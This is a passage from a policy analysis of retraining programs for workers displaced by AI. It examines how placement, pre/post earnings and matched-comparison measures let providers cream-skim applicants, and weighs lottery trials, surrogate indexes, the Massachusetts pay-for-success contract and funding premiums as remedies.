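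They then paired each trainee with a similar person who had received only job-search help from the public employment service. Both people in a pair left their programs in the same year and came from the same broad occupational group and the same fifth of the exposure scale. Within those limits, they matched people as closely as possible on age, sex, race, schooling, benefits and location. The gain from training is the difference between the pair's quarterly earnings over the three quarters after they left their programs.

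| Trainees | Earnings per quarter before | Gain per quarter | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| From more exposed occupations | $10,949 | $1,466 | $12,415 |
| From less exposed occupations | $9,680 | $1,945 | $11,625 |
| Aiming for more exposed occupations | $11,530 | $1,039 | $12,569 |
| Aiming for less exposed occupations | $9,340 | $2,272 | $11,612 |

Trainees from exposed jobs gained about 25 percent less than the others, but the occupation they were aiming for mattered more. Those aiming at exposed work gained $1,039, which is 54 percent less than the $2,272 for people aiming at less exposed work. Hyman and colleagues put the penalty for aiming at exposed work at 29 percent because they compare the $1,039 with the $1,466 that all trainees from exposed jobs gained. People aiming at exposed work and people aiming at less exposed work had different jobs and pay beforehand, though, so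 the choice of target may not explain all of the difference.

The last column roughly estimates what each group would earn after training, assuming its pay would otherwise have stayed the same. On that assumption, trainees aiming for exposed occupations end up with the highest earnings but the smallest gain. A funder that ranked courses by their graduates' pay would put the courses that helped least at the top. WIOA's federal model partly corrects for this by adjusting for previous earnings, but Wisconsin's local model does not.

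Hyman and colleagues also estimate that 25 to 40 percent of occupations are "AI retrainable". An occupation counts if, on average, its trainees moved to work at least as exposed to AI as their matches' new work and their pay rose at least as much. The lower figure uses the machine-learning score, and the higher one uses a newer measure of how much a language model could speed up each task. Among trainees who began in highly exposed jobs, the share was only 21 to 23 percent.

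Former customer service representatives score poorly on this measure because they tend to become truck drivers and movers, jobs that are less exposed to AI. A low score therefore doesn't mean that a worker is hard to place. A placement test would count a move into truck driving as a success, and the driver probably would too.

In a revised version of their paper, with data through 2024, Hyman and colleagues report that the gain for people from exposed jobs rose from about $900 a quarter before 2020 to $2,900 in 2022–24. They attribute most of the rise to moves into less exposed work. They noted in the earlier version that gains were largest in the years when employers were shortest of workers, which would also help explain the rise.

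### What the comparison leaves out

Hyman and colleagues did not match people on past earnings, yet trainees and their matches had earned almost the same before they enrolled, which is reassuring. Still, trainees either chose training or had a caseworker steer them to it. If caseworkers gave vouchers to the more confident applicants, the estimated gain from training would include the benefits of that confidence. Also, 30 percent of trainees from exposed jobs had a job when they entered, compared with 20 percent of their matches.

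The main sample covers only people with earnings in all three quarters before the program and all three after it. This excludes anyone who had been out of work for a full quarter before enrolling or who took more than a few months to find a job afterward. Hyman and colleagues found nearly the same gains when they allowed for quarters with no earnings, but they do not report how many people found work, so the study provides little evidence about placement. Many records also lacked occupation codes, which helped cut the sample to 108,215 spells. Trainees spent almost two quarters longer in their programs than their matches did, and the estimates leave out any pay they gave up in that time.

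These workers held jobs in occupations that AI might affect, mostly in years before it affected them. A cashier who lost her job in 2014 counts as highly exposed, although language models did not cause her job loss. Her experience is useful evidence about cashiers who retrain, but less useful evidence about what happens when many office occupations shrink at once.

Lottery trials find much smaller gains. Anthropic's *Reviewing the evidence on worker retraining programs*, which combines 56 randomized US studies, puts the average gain at roughly $1,000 a year per person offered a place. If only half of those offered a place enrolled, the gain would be about $2,000 per trainee, compared with nearly $5,900 a year for the matched estimate of $1,466 a quarter. The trials mostly cover other people and other programs, and their averages include people who never found work. But a gap this wide suggests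 that part of the matched estimate reflects who got into training.

### Back at work for less money

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026), 3.3 million people lost a job between 2023 and 2025 that they had held for at least three years, and 66 percent of them were working again in January 2026. That rate varied little by the kind of job lost, from 65 percent for service workers to 69 percent for sales and office workers. It differed much more by age, at 73 percent for people aged 25 to 54 and 57 percent for those aged 55 to 64. Across regions, it ranged from about 60 to 73 percent.

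A provider choosing between two laid-off office managers, aged 40 and 60, therefore has a clear reason to take the younger one. The survey can't show which of them a course would help more.

Many of those who found work took a pay cut. Of the 1.34 million people who went from one full-time job to another and reported their old pay, 49 percent were earning at least as much as before, down from 62 percent two years earlier. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Long-tenured displaced workers who lost full-time wage and salary jobs* shows that 369,000 of them, or 28 percent, were earning at least a fifth less. The share was about 30 percent among people from finance and from professional and business services, which employ many office workers.

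A placement rate counts any new job as a success, whatever it pays. A benefits administrator who used to earn $58,000 and now earns $36,000 at a clinic's front desk raises the rate as much as one who got her old salary back. Experienced office workers may therefore be attractive to providers because they can find some job, even at lower pay.

*How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) reviews conflicting research on how education affects pay losses after displacement. One study found that college graduates lost 20 percent of their pay and high school dropouts only 3 percent, while a Swedish study found smaller losses among the better educated. If the first study is right, a graduate is a good prospect for a provider paid for placements but a bad one for a provider judged by how much of the old wage the new job replaces, as agencies were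 under WIA.

Savings can also delay a trainee's placement. People with savings can afford to search for longer, and Manning and Aguirre report that this usually makes little difference to their eventual pay. A laid-off analyst with a year's savings is in a much better position than a receptionist with none, but the receptionist may have to take the first job she is offered, so she may be the one who counts as placed in the second quarter after exit.

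*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026) covers about 23 million spells in WIOA programs, most of which involved job-search help and no training. Its index of success gives equal weight to the change in a person's pay and to whether the new job involves less routine work. A participant's previous occupation and industry predicted success best, followed by the local workforce board. Age, low income and schooling added much less, partly because a person's old job is already a good indicator of all three.

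They also found that 45 percent of participants with usable records returned to the industry they had come from, and 27 percent to the same occupation. These people may have found work more through their old contacts than through the program. Apprenticeships had the highest success rates, but employers had already picked those trainees.

People who had earned little did well on the index because it measures gains and they had the most room to improve. They would lower a provider's median earnings, though, so they are hard cases when providers are judged on pay.

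### Jobs that change before anyone counts them

Suppose a laid-off clerk starts a one-year bookkeeping course in January 2027. Under WIOA, her program will record whether she has a job in the summer of 2028 and again in early 2029, at least 18 months after she chose the occupation. The job market for bookkeepers could be quite different by then, since the employment gap for young workers in exposed occupations widened by four points in less than a year.

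A provider can't control whether the jobs it trains people for disappear, but it would bear part of the cost if they did. It could protect itself by offering shorter courses or by enrolling people who have other work to return to. If bookkeeping jobs disappear, a former sales manager on a bookkeeping course can probably return to sales and will still count as employed under a test that accepts any job. A former clerk may have no job to return to. A provider that enrolled only people like the sales manager could therefore report good results from a course that no longer led to bookkeeping jobs.

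Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment fell in occupations that depend on knowledge people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, and that experienced workers' employment rose in occupations that depend on knowledge gained through practice. Short courses mostly teach textbook knowledge. If employers want that knowledge only from people who also have practical knowledge, courses will have their best results with trainees who already know the work.

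### Targets built on old data

The quality of an adjusted target depends on the past results used to set it. WIOA's federal model for program years 2024 and 2025 uses data that end in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. The year-end update uses newer data, but they still cover people who left their programs some time earlier.

The share of an industry's displaced workers who find new jobs can change sharply within two years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2024) reports that 90 percent of displaced government workers had found new jobs by January 2024, compared with 47 percent of those from the information industry, which includes telecommunications. In the survey two years later, the figures were 58 percent for government and 77 percent for information.

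If an agency whose targets came from the earlier survey enrolled 100 former government workers in 2026, its target would be 90 placements, but it could expect only 58 if its services had no effect. If it enrolled 100 people from the information industry instead, its target would be 47, and it could expect 77 even if its services had no effect. The agency would therefore do better against its targets by enrolling information workers, even if its services helped only the government workers. An official who checked only the average would miss this problem, because the reemployment rate for all displaced workers barely moved, from 65.7 to 66.1 percent.

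These are small groups, and the bureau changed its industry categories between the surveys, so the real swing may be smaller. WIOA's federal model would not make exactly this mistake, because it doesn't use a participant's own former industry or occupation. For the same reason, it can't lower a target when AI cuts hiring in one occupation but not in another. It would reflect the change only to the extent that the change affected variables in the model, such as state unemployment. Until then, an agency that enrolled people from the shrinking occupation would miss its target however well it taught them.

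### Training people who still have jobs

Some AI training is for people who want to keep their jobs. Suppose 100 employed insurance clerks take a course on AI tools, and 6 of them lose their jobs within a year, compared with 10 who would have lost them without it. The course saved four jobs but has no placements to count, because nobody moved from unemployment into work. If the funder instead counts everyone who has a job afterward, the course scores 94 percent, but a course that taught the clerks nothing would have scored 90.

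The provider could score higher still by enrolling clerks at firms with no plans to cut staff. Perhaps 99 of 100 such clerks would keep their jobs with or without the course. This cream-skimming would be hard to detect, since these clerks may have the same age, schooling and pay as clerks at firms that do plan cuts.

A general course in AI skills doesn't prepare people for a particular occupation, so a funder can't judge it by whether graduates find work in the occupation they trained for. The funder can use certificates or test scores instead, but a clerk who was already good with computers will do well on both.

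### Predicting who will succeed

An agency with enough past records could forecast results for each applicant by computer. Jacobs and Canedy trained a machine-learning model on WIOA records to predict who would improve on their index. About 60 percent of the people in their test sample did. Among those the model expected to improve, 74 percent did so, compared with 34 percent of those it expected not to. An agency that filled its places from the first group could therefore raise its success rate from 60 percent to about 74 without teaching anyone better. (A forecast at the front desk would probably be a little less accurate, because the model also used the type of service each person went on to receive.)

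Jacobs and Canedy built the model for research, not to select applicants, and they stress that its predictions do not estimate the program's effect. It is unclear whether any US agency or provider uses such a tool to decide whom to admit. Australia uses statistical profiling to triage jobseekers, not to decide admission.

An agency could use the same forecast to find the applicants who will score well, or to find those who will struggle and give them more help. Neither use would identify the people who would gain most from retraining, because the records don't show how participants would have done without it.

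## Measuring gains instead of outcomes

A funder that wants to pay for gains has to estimate what trainees would have earned without the course. It can base this estimate on their past pay, the pay of similar people who did not train, or the pay of applicants who lost a lottery for places.

### Earnings before and after

A state can use wage records it already holds to calculate trainees' pre/post earnings gains, the change in their pay from before the program to after it. Valand and Avins (2026) report in *Fund What Pays* that Texas publishes trainees' earlier earnings beside their earnings one, three and five years after exit. They want every state to publish gains for each course on its list of approved providers. A bill reintroduced in Congress in April 2026 would add a federal measure of earnings gains relative to a program's cost.

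Valand and Avins argue that paying for gains answers the objection that outcome targets encourage cream-skimming, and it does answer part of it. A provider that moves people from $18 an hour to $20 has the same outcome as one that moves people from $10 to $20, but a much smaller gain. A provider also gets no credit for enrolling someone who has always earned $60,000 and goes on earning it.

Measuring pre/post gains assumes that trainees would otherwise have kept earning what they earned before, but people often enroll just after their earnings have dropped. Suppose a cook normally earns $30,000 a year. Her restaurant closes, she earns only $15,000 over the next year, and then she starts a course. She would have found another kitchen job and earned $30,000 again without the course, and she earns $32,000 after taking it. The course's impact is $2,000, but her pre/post gain is $17,000. A course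 that taught her nothing would still have shown a gain of $15,000. If the course cost $5,000, it would appear to return $3.40 on the dollar, when it actually returned 40 cents.

In 1978, the economist Orley Ashenfelter documented the fall in trainees' earnings before enrollment, now called "Ashenfelter's dip". Early evaluators tended to call a program a success if its trainees' earnings rose faster than other workers' earnings. *Methods Used to Evaluate Employment and Training Programs in the Past* explains that this overstated the programs' effects because people who enroll at a low point have more room to recover than the average worker, with or without training.

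A lottery trial in Greater Boston gives an idea of how large the error can be. English for Advancement combines English classes with job coaching for people who speak limited English. *Stepping Up* (Roder and Elliott, 2020) compared 408 applicants who won a place with 382 who did not. In the quarter of the lottery, both groups earned about $2,800 on average. Two years later the winners earned about $5,300 a quarter, a pre/post gain of $2,500. The losers earned nearly $4,600, a gain of $1,800, so roughly 70 percent of the winners' gain would have happened without the program. Not all of the losers' gain was recovery from a temporary dip in earnings. Unemployment was also very low, the state raised its minimum wage, and more than a quarter of the applicants had arrived in the United States within the past year and were still settling in.

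A provider paid according to how much participants' wages rise after enrollment has an incentive to enroll people whose pay is about to rise anyway, such as skilled workers who have just lost a job, recent immigrants, parents returning to full-time work, and people in their early twenties. Many of them would look disadvantaged in wage records from before enrollment.

Using an earlier baseline reduces the problem. Minnesota compares trainees' later pay with their pay two to five quarters before they enrolled, an approach Valand and Avins recommend for avoiding the dip. If the cook's baseline were the $30,000 she earned before the restaurant closed, her gain would be $2,000, which is correct. An earlier baseline works when the period of low pay is short and trainees could still earn their old pay.

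### When the old job is gone

Displaced workers may not regain their old pay. Suppose an analyst earned $90,000 until her employer automated her team's work, and a clerk earned $25,000 before his office closed.

| | Analyst | Clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly pay before the layoff | $90,000 | $25,000 |
| Later pay without training | $50,000 | $33,000 |
| Later pay with training | $60,000 | $36,000 |
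| Pre/post earnings gain | −$30,000 | +$11,000 |
| Share of old pay recovered | 67% | 144% |
| Impact | +$10,000 | +$3,000 |

Training helps the analyst more than three times as much as it helps the clerk, but the pre/post measure shows a large loss for her and a sizable gain for the clerk. A provider judged on this measure would enroll the clerk and turn the analyst away. The provider could teach the clerk nothing and still score $8,000.

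The measure rewards good teaching once someone enrolls, since every extra dollar the analyst earns because of the course raises her score by a dollar. Like the placement rate, it causes problems mainly in admissions.

The share of old pay recovered, which WIA used for displaced workers, also ranks the clerk first and distorts teaching. Training raises the clerk's share by 12 points and the analyst's by 11, so the clerk's $3,000 gain counts slightly more than the analyst's $10,000 gain. A funder might want that, because $3,000 probably matters more to someone earning $33,000. But then it should set the extra weight for low earners itself, rather than let it depend on what each person's last employer paid.

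The baseline date can affect the measured gain more than the course does. Under Minnesota's rule, if the analyst enrolls just after losing her job, her baseline is $90,000 and her gain is −$30,000. If she enrolls a year and a half after the layoff and has earned nothing since, her baseline is zero and her gain is +$60,000 for the same course and the same job. A provider could therefore improve its figures by seeking out well-qualified people who have long been out of work, or by asking recently laid-off applicants to come back later.

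### Comparing trainees with similar people

A funder can compare trainees' pay with that of similar people who did not train, instead of with the trainees' old pay. Hyman and colleagues did this for workers from AI-exposed jobs. If an analyst earns $60,000 after a course, and similar analysts who lost $90,000 jobs in the same year but did not train now earn $50,000, the funder can credit the course with $10,000. If a clerk earns $36,000 after a course and similar untrained clerks earn $33,000, the funder can credit the clerk's course with $3,000. The analyst's course then correctly ranks higher, and a provider gains nothing by choosing the clerk.

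Finding workers who resemble trainees in the ways that matter is difficult. Ashenfelter and Card (1985), in *Using the Longitudinal Structure of Earnings to Estimate the Effect of Training*, studied CETA, JTPA's predecessor, and found that trainees' earnings differed from other workers' in permanent ways, in temporary ways such as a recent bad year, and in how fast they grew. Subtracting each person's past pay removes only the permanent difference. Ashenfelter and Card estimated that CETA raised men's earnings by about $300 a year if earnings in the year before training determined who enrolled. Their data could not establish whether that was true.

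Matching on past earnings alone may not be enough either. Heckman and Smith, in *The Pre-Program Earnings Dip and the Determinants of Participation*, found that enrollment depended more on changes in whether people were working, looking for work or neither than on changes in their earnings. They suggest that training programs often serve as a form of job search. Someone who has just started looking for work is more likely both to enroll and to find a job soon, so comparing participants with people who are not looking makes the program seem more effective than it is. Heckman and Smith removed much of this bias by comparing people who were equally likely to enroll.

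Wage records alone are not enough for a fair comparison of workers displaced by AI. They don't show whether a person with no earnings last quarter was looking for work, ill or caring for a child. Unemployment claims help identify the job seekers, but most states' wage records also lack occupations, which the comparison needs.

Even with rich data, providers can select people on traits that nobody records. In the running example, 65 percent of the confident half of type B find work with training, and 55 percent find work without it. In the other half, 35 percent find work with training and 15 percent without it. Suppose the state compares each trainee with a type B person who did not train, but cannot tell which half anyone belongs to. In its comparison group, 35 percent find work.

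| Whom the provider trains | Trainees who find work | Measured gain | True impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type B, both halves equally | 50% | 15 points | 15 points |
| Confident half only | 65% | 30 points | 10 points |
| Other half only | 35% | 0 points | 20 points |
| Confident half, in a course that teaches nothing | 55% | 20 points | 0 points |

A provider can double its measured gain by choosing people who benefit less, so a useless course can show a larger gain than an honestly run one. Adjusting for earnings histories would reduce this error, since confident people have usually worked more, but would not remove it. The same error can appear without any selection by staff if more motivated people are more likely to sign up.

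In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde took an employment program that had assigned places by lottery and estimated its effect again with the methods economists use when there is no lottery. *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data* reports that many of the standard methods did not reproduce the lottery's result. Methods and data have improved since then, but a funder using matched comparisons still cannot tell from the estimate alone whether it is accurate.

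### Choosing trainees by lottery

In a lottery trial, a provider gets no advantage from selecting only confident applicants, because the applicants who lose the lottery are confident too. In the example, the provider would score 10 points for training the confident half and 20 for training the other half. Its expected score would be zero if the course taught nothing. It can raise its expected score only by teaching better or by choosing people who gain more.

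The Boston trial shows that an outcome measure and a lottery can rank applicants differently. The earnings are for the second year after the lottery.

| Situation on applying | Winners' earnings | Losers' earnings | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had a job | $22,115 | $21,469 | $646 |
| Unemployed, had worked in the US | $20,701 | $13,533 | $7,168 |
| Never worked in the US | $16,289 | $15,954 | $335 |

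A provider judged on earnings would prefer applicants who already had jobs, but those applicants gained little. Roder and Elliott found that unemployed applicants with some American work experience gained the most, and that the difference between them and the other two groups was statistically significant. They call the analysis exploratory because the trial was not designed to compare groups of this size, so the true differences may be smaller.

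The drawback is the number of people a trial needs. Let p₁ be the share of winners who find work and p₀ the share of losers. The number required in each group is roughly

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

The 7.85 reflects the conventions that a trial should have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect and only a 5 percent chance of reporting one when there is none. For type B, where 50 percent of winners and 35 percent of losers find work, the formula gives about 170 people per group. For type A, where the rates are 84 and 80 percent, it gives about 1,440, because a smaller impact takes more people to distinguish from luck.

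These figures are for a trial in which every winner takes the course. About 40 percent of the winners in the National JTPA Study never enrolled. If the same share of type B winners did not enroll, the difference between winners and losers would shrink from 15 points to 9, and the trial would need about 460 people per group.

A course with 20 places a year would therefore need more than eight years to train 170 type B people, and would have to turn away another 170 by lottery. Ranking providers would take even larger samples. Distinguishing a provider that adds 15 points from one that adds 10 would take about 3,000 people per group at each provider.

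The Boston program's interim results varied widely by site. Across the five sites large enough to report, each with 78 to 288 people in the trial, the estimated effect on yearly earnings ranged from a loss of $5,806 to a gain of $5,918. The loss was in downtown Boston, and it was unlikely to be due to chance alone. Roder and Elliott could not explain it, but suggested that people who lost the lottery there may have found other training nearby. A lottery measures what a program adds to whatever else is available, so a provider in a town with no alternatives tends to score better than an equally good one in a city with many. The higher score may be a sensible reason to fund the first provider, but it isn't evidence of better teaching.

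A funder can get a large enough sample by pooling data from several years or from several providers that teach the same course. The funder then learns whether the course works, but providers that share a result have less reason to improve their own teaching.

### A contract that paid on lottery results

Massachusetts has paid for training based partly on the results of a lottery. In 2016 it signed a contract to expand four programs at Jewish Vocational Service (JVS), the nonprofit that runs English for Advancement. Private investors put up $12.43 million, and the state agreed to pay up to $15 million depending on results. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Amended and Restated Pay for Success Contract* (2016) sets a different measure for each program.

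| Program | What the state measures | What it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid Employment, for newcomers with little English | Earnings in the second year after enrolling | $1.80 for each dollar earned |
| Skills Training, for people with better English and some US work history | Those earnings minus earnings in the second year before enrolling | $2 for each dollar gained |
| English for Advancement | Second-year earnings of lottery winners minus those of losers | $2 for each dollar of difference, per winner |
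| Bridges to College | Whether students earn at least 12 college credits and no more than 3 remedial ones | About $10,000 per student who does |

The state also paid $400 for each person enrolled. The Nonprofit Finance Fund's *Massachusetts Pathways to Economic Advancement* (2017) explains that the measures match each program's purpose, and that having several gave investors more than one way to earn their money back.

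The choice of measure greatly changes what the state pays. In the final results for all 1,952 people in the trial, lottery winners earned $18,701 in the second year and losers earned $17,525, according to Arnold Ventures' *Earnings and Employment Impacts in the English for Advancement (EfA) Randomized Trial*. At $2 for each dollar of difference, the state would owe about $2,350 per winner. Under the Rapid Employment formula, it would owe about $33,700 per winner, and the same formula would give $31,500 for each loser, although the program had not served them.

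Rapid Employment serves people with less English, who would probably earn less without help. But paying $1.80 instead of $2 amounts to assuming that they would have earned only a tenth as much without the program. In the English for Advancement trial, even lottery losers who had never worked in the United States earned nearly $16,000 in the second year.

The contract also counted people differently. It dated enrollment from the eleventh day of services, so people who left Rapid Employment or Skills Training in the first ten days did not count toward earnings. In English for Advancement, everyone who won the lottery counted, including those who never came to class, so a provider could not improve that result by waiting to see who stayed.

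JVS had little financial reason to select the applicants most likely to succeed. According to Harvard Kennedy School's *Massachusetts Pathways to Economic Advancement*, its payments for services did not depend on results, although it could earn a success fee for outstanding ones. The investors carried most of the risk. The contract also said that people already earning $14 an hour or more for at least 20 hours a week could not join English for Advancement, which kept out many people who were doing well without help.

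The payment formula was generous to investors in that the state paid for any positive difference, even if it was not statistically significant, and did not take money back if a later estimate was lower. A program with no effect would have had a better than even chance of earning a payment.

The final gain of $1,175 a year, or 6.7 percent, was significant only at the 10 percent level. People whose second year ended before the pandemic gained $2,478, while the later group had no significant gain. If the full gain applied to all 1,099 winners, it would be worth about $2.6 million under the formula, while serving them at $5,000 each would cost roughly $5.5 million. The state was paying for only one year of higher earnings, and a gain that lasted several years would be worth much more. Social Finance's *The End of the MA Pathways Program and a Path Forward* reports that the state repaid investors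 when the program did well, but gives no total.

Measuring all this cost little, mainly because the state already held the earnings data. The evaluator's fee was at most $460,000, under 4 percent of the investors' money. Finding enough people was harder. JVS had to advertise on the radio and go door to door, since jobs were plentiful and new immigration policies may have made some people wary of signing up. Two other projects, in Massachusetts and New York, each offered about $12 million for meeting targets on employment and reoffending, according to the U.S. Department of Labor (2022). Abt Associates' *Process Study of DOL's Pay for Success Pilots* (2022) describes enrollment problems in both.

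### Predicting the long run from early results

An evaluation that assigns places by lottery and follows applicants for two years can still miss most of a program's effect. It would have done so at Project QUEST, where earnings gains appeared only after the second year. Longer follow-up would capture such gains, but providers cannot wait a decade to be paid.

In a 2019 paper, Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed the *surrogate index*, a way to estimate a program's long-run impact sooner. A researcher first uses old records to learn how early results, such as employment in each of the first six quarters, predict later ones. The researcher then uses that relationship to predict later results for applicants who won a place in a new program and for those who didn't. The difference between the two groups' predictions is the estimated long-run impact.

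Suppose old records show that people who have a job 18 months after applying spend 70 percent of the following years in work, while people without one spend 30 percent. If a course raises employment at 18 months by 15 points, the index predicts a 6-point rise in the share of later years spent in work (0.15 × 40).

JTPA's short-run measures did not reliably predict its impact on different groups, but they measured outcomes rather than gains. The index starts from the difference between lottery winners and losers, so it still requires a lottery or a very good comparison group. Without one, it would project the advantages of trainees chosen for their good prospects further into the future.

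Athey and colleagues tested the method on a California program for welfare recipients that had used a lottery. With only the first year and a half of employment data, they could have estimated its effect on average employment over nine years. The estimate would also have been more precise than one based on the nine years of actual results, with a standard error 35 percent smaller.

That result is encouraging, but it comes from one program and depends on two assumptions. The first is that the program changes people's later work only through the early results in the index. This assumption fails, and the index understates the gain, if a nursing license raises pay for decades but has not yet done so after two years, as probably happened at Project QUEST. Adding credentials to the index would help if the old records show what those credentials turned out to be worth. The assumption can also fail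 in the other direction if a provider paid on the index hurries people into any job that will last until the 18-month check. In the index, these people look the same as people who found steady work, but their employment may not last as long.

The other assumption is that early results still predict later ones as they did in the old records. An index built on bookkeepers' careers in the 2010s would count a bookkeeping job at 18 months as the start of years of steady work. If AI is now replacing bookkeepers, the index will overstate the value of a bookkeeping course, and a larger lottery will not correct the error.

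## Payment and admission rules that limit selection

A course with 20 places a year is too small for a lottery trial, so many funders will go on paying for outcomes. They can still make cream-skimming less profitable by changing how much they pay for each trainee, who decides on admission, and whose results count, though each change leaves providers some new way to improve their figures.

### Paying more for people who are harder to place

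Suppose a course costs the provider $4,000 per trainee and the funder pays only for placements. In the running example, 84 percent of type A trainees and 50 percent of type B trainees find work after training. The provider breaks even at about $4,760 per placement for type A ($4,000 ÷ 0.84) and $8,000 for type B ($4,000 ÷ 0.50). If the funder pays $8,000 for everyone, the provider makes an average of $2,720 on each type A trainee and nothing on type B. If the funder pays each group's break-even price, the provider has no reason to prefer either type.

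The funder, however, should prefer type B. Training raises type A's chance of work by only 4 percentage points, so each extra job costs $100,000 ($4,000 ÷ 0.04), compared with about $26,700 for type B. A funder with limited money should therefore pay somewhat more than $8,000 for type B, or stop paying to train type A applicants and send them to job-search help instead.

The break-even price for type B is 68 percent higher than for type A, a bigger premium than most funders have tried. Tennessee's 2010 formula for funding universities paid 40 percent extra for each low-income or adult student who met one of its goals. In the running example, a 40 percent premium would leave the provider about $670 short on each type B trainee. Gándara and Rutherford, in *Mitigating unintended impacts*, cite interviews in which some Tennessee officials said the premium was too small to make those students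 a priority. The state later raised the premium.

### How colleges responded to premiums

Most of the evidence on premiums comes from public colleges. In 2020, 32 states tied part of their college funding to results such as graduation, and many paid premiums for students who were low-income, from racial minorities or older.

Gándara and Rutherford followed 251 public universities from 1993 to 2014 and compared those with premiums in their formulas to those without. Universities with premiums later enrolled larger shares of low-income and Hispanic students. But a premium for low-income students was associated with 8 percent fewer Black students. Gándara and Rutherford suggest that universities may have responded by recruiting low-income and minority students who were not Black. If so, the universities were selecting within the groups that the premiums covered.

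Kelchen (2018), in *New Research on Equity Provisions in State Performance Funding Policies*, concluded that premiums at least weaken the incentive to enroll fewer at-risk students. He found gains for Black students but none for other minorities or for students with Pell Grants, nearly the opposite of the other result. He compared universities that had premiums with universities whose funding did not depend on results. The comparison matters because a premium might undo the harm of paying for results without improving on a formula that ignores them.

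The largest study, *The Impact of Performance Funding Policy Design on College Access and Selectivity* (Rosinger, Ortagus and colleagues, 2021), covered 581 universities from 1997 to 2019 and used newer statistical methods. It found no overall change in enrollment of low-income, minority and adult students, whether or not a state's formula rewarded serving them. At the most selective universities, the number of students on federal grants fell even where the formula included a measure for low-income students.

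One explanation is that little money was at stake. In 2019, the median university under such a formula had about 8 percent of its state funding tied to results, and the premium affected only part of that. A training provider that depends on placement fees would have more reason to respond. But higher stakes have not clearly helped students finish. *Incentivizing Equity*, a study of Tennessee and Ohio, generally found no effect or a negative effect on the number of credentials students earned, despite bonuses for underrepresented groups.

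### Texas raises the stakes and then cuts the premiums

Texas has gone further than most states in tying community college funding to results. Since a 2023 law, about 95 percent of the colleges' formula funding has depended on them. A college earned 25 percent more for a student with a Pell Grant, 25 percent more for one who arrived underprepared, and 50 percent more for one aged 25 or over, and it could combine these premiums.

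*Rewiring Community College Finance* (Atkins, 2026) reports that credentials rose from about 98,400 in 2023 to 121,700 in 2025. Credentials in high-demand fields rose 27 percent in the first year at four North Texas colleges, according to the Dallas Regional Chamber's *Community college outcomes spike following overhaul of state funding model*. They rose 39 percent among disadvantaged students and 44 percent among adults, which is the pattern the premiums should produce.

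These are before-and-after figures from a business group that supported the law. Texas colleges had awarded almost 126,000 credentials in 2019, so much of the rise was a recovery from the pandemic. A college can also collect more premiums by persuading its current students to apply for Pell Grants.

By 2026, paying colleges for their results cost more than the legislature had budgeted. The state cut the premiums to 20, 20 and 40 percent (Martinez 2026, *State Policy Update*). For a type B trainee over 25 with a Pell Grant, at a base price of $4,760 per placement, the provider would have made about $170 before the cut and would lose about $190 after it. The Texas Tribune quotes a state official calling the changes necessary to keep the program financially sustainable. Cutting every payment by the same percentage would at least have kept the relative reward for serving these students.

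The Texas premiums would also be poorly suited to workers displaced by AI. A college would earn the largest premium for a laid-off 40-year-old analyst, although she is fairly easy to place, and no age premium for a 23-year-old who had never found an office job. According to the Texas Higher Education Coordinating Board's *Community College Finance Overview*, the premiums recognize the higher cost of educating some students. But a provider paid by placement needs a premium for type B trainees even if they cost no more to teach, because fewer of them will find work.

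### Letting someone else choose the trainees

A funder can stop providers from choosing whom they admit. For example, the training agency could test applicants against a published minimum and hold a lottery among those who pass. Program staff are poor at predicting how much the program will help each applicant, so a lottery would match people to training almost as well as staff would. The applicants who weren't selected would give the funder a comparison group.

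The provider could still influence who enters the draw. It might advertise only at companies with well-qualified staff, or hold classes at hours that suit people with savings. The draw also doesn't favor the people who would gain most. If 59 of every 100 qualified applicants are type A, about 59 of every 100 trainees will be too. Giving each type B applicant two tickets would raise type B's share to roughly 58 of every 100 places, if there are many more applicants than places. The agency could also offer everyone a few weeks of job-search help before the draw, and some people who need no training would find work and drop out.

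The agency can also refer people to a provider that is not allowed to refuse them, as Britain's Work Programme did. If two providers teach the same course and the agency assigns people between them at random, both get the same mix of trainees, apart from chance differences, so the funder can compare their placement rates directly. Detecting a difference between placement rates of 50 and 45 percent would take about 1,560 trainees at each provider. Detecting the same difference with a separate admission lottery at each provider would take about 6,000 applicants at each, including those not admitted. But comparing two providers shows only which is better, not whether either one helps trainees find work.

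Referral also lets the training agency choose who is sent to providers, and because the agency has its own WIOA targets, it might refer only its most promising clients. A ban on refusals could put someone who reads at a 4th-grade level into a networking course they can't follow. But letting providers decide who is unsuitable invites selection, as Koning and Heinrich found in the Netherlands. A reasonable compromise is to allow refusals only when an applicant fails the published test, with agency staff giving the test.

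### Making sure that trainees get the course

Admitting trainees by lottery or banning refusals does not ensure that a provider teaches them. The table compares ways to pay a provider for 100 type B trainees, of whom 35 would find work without the course and 50 with it. Teaching all 100 costs $400,000.

| Payment rule | Funder pays if the provider teaches | Provider keeps if it teaches | Provider keeps if it doesn't |
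|---|---|---|---|
| $8,000 per placement | $400,000 | $0 | $280,000 |
| $26,667 per placement | $1,333,000 | $933,000 | $933,000 |
| $32,000 per placement after the 35th | $480,000 | $80,000 | About $60,000 |
| $3,500 per trainee for verified teaching, plus $1,200 per placement of a trainee it taught | $410,000 | $10,000 | $0 |

If the funder pays a flat fee per placement, teaching is worthwhile for the training provider only when the fee exceeds $26,667, the cost of producing one extra job. At fees that high, the funder pays more than three times what the courses cost.

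The third rule is a version of what Carter and Whitworth call accelerator pricing, in which the payment per job rises as a provider places more of its clients. Here the funder pays only for placements beyond the 35 it would expect without any teaching. A provider that teaches nothing still gets about $60,000 on average, because its placements sometimes exceed 35 by chance. The rule costs far less than a high flat fee, but only if someone other than the provider chooses the trainees. A provider that could enroll 100 type A trainees would expect 80 placements without teaching anyone and would collect about $1.4 million.

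The last rule is the cheapest that still rewards teaching, but the funder has to check that the teaching happened. Carter and Whitworth report that people in Britain's Work Programme often did not know what service their contractor had promised or how to complain. A funder should therefore set the hours itself, tell each trainee what to expect, and call some of them during the course. The funder can use these calls to confirm that a class took place, but not to judge its quality.

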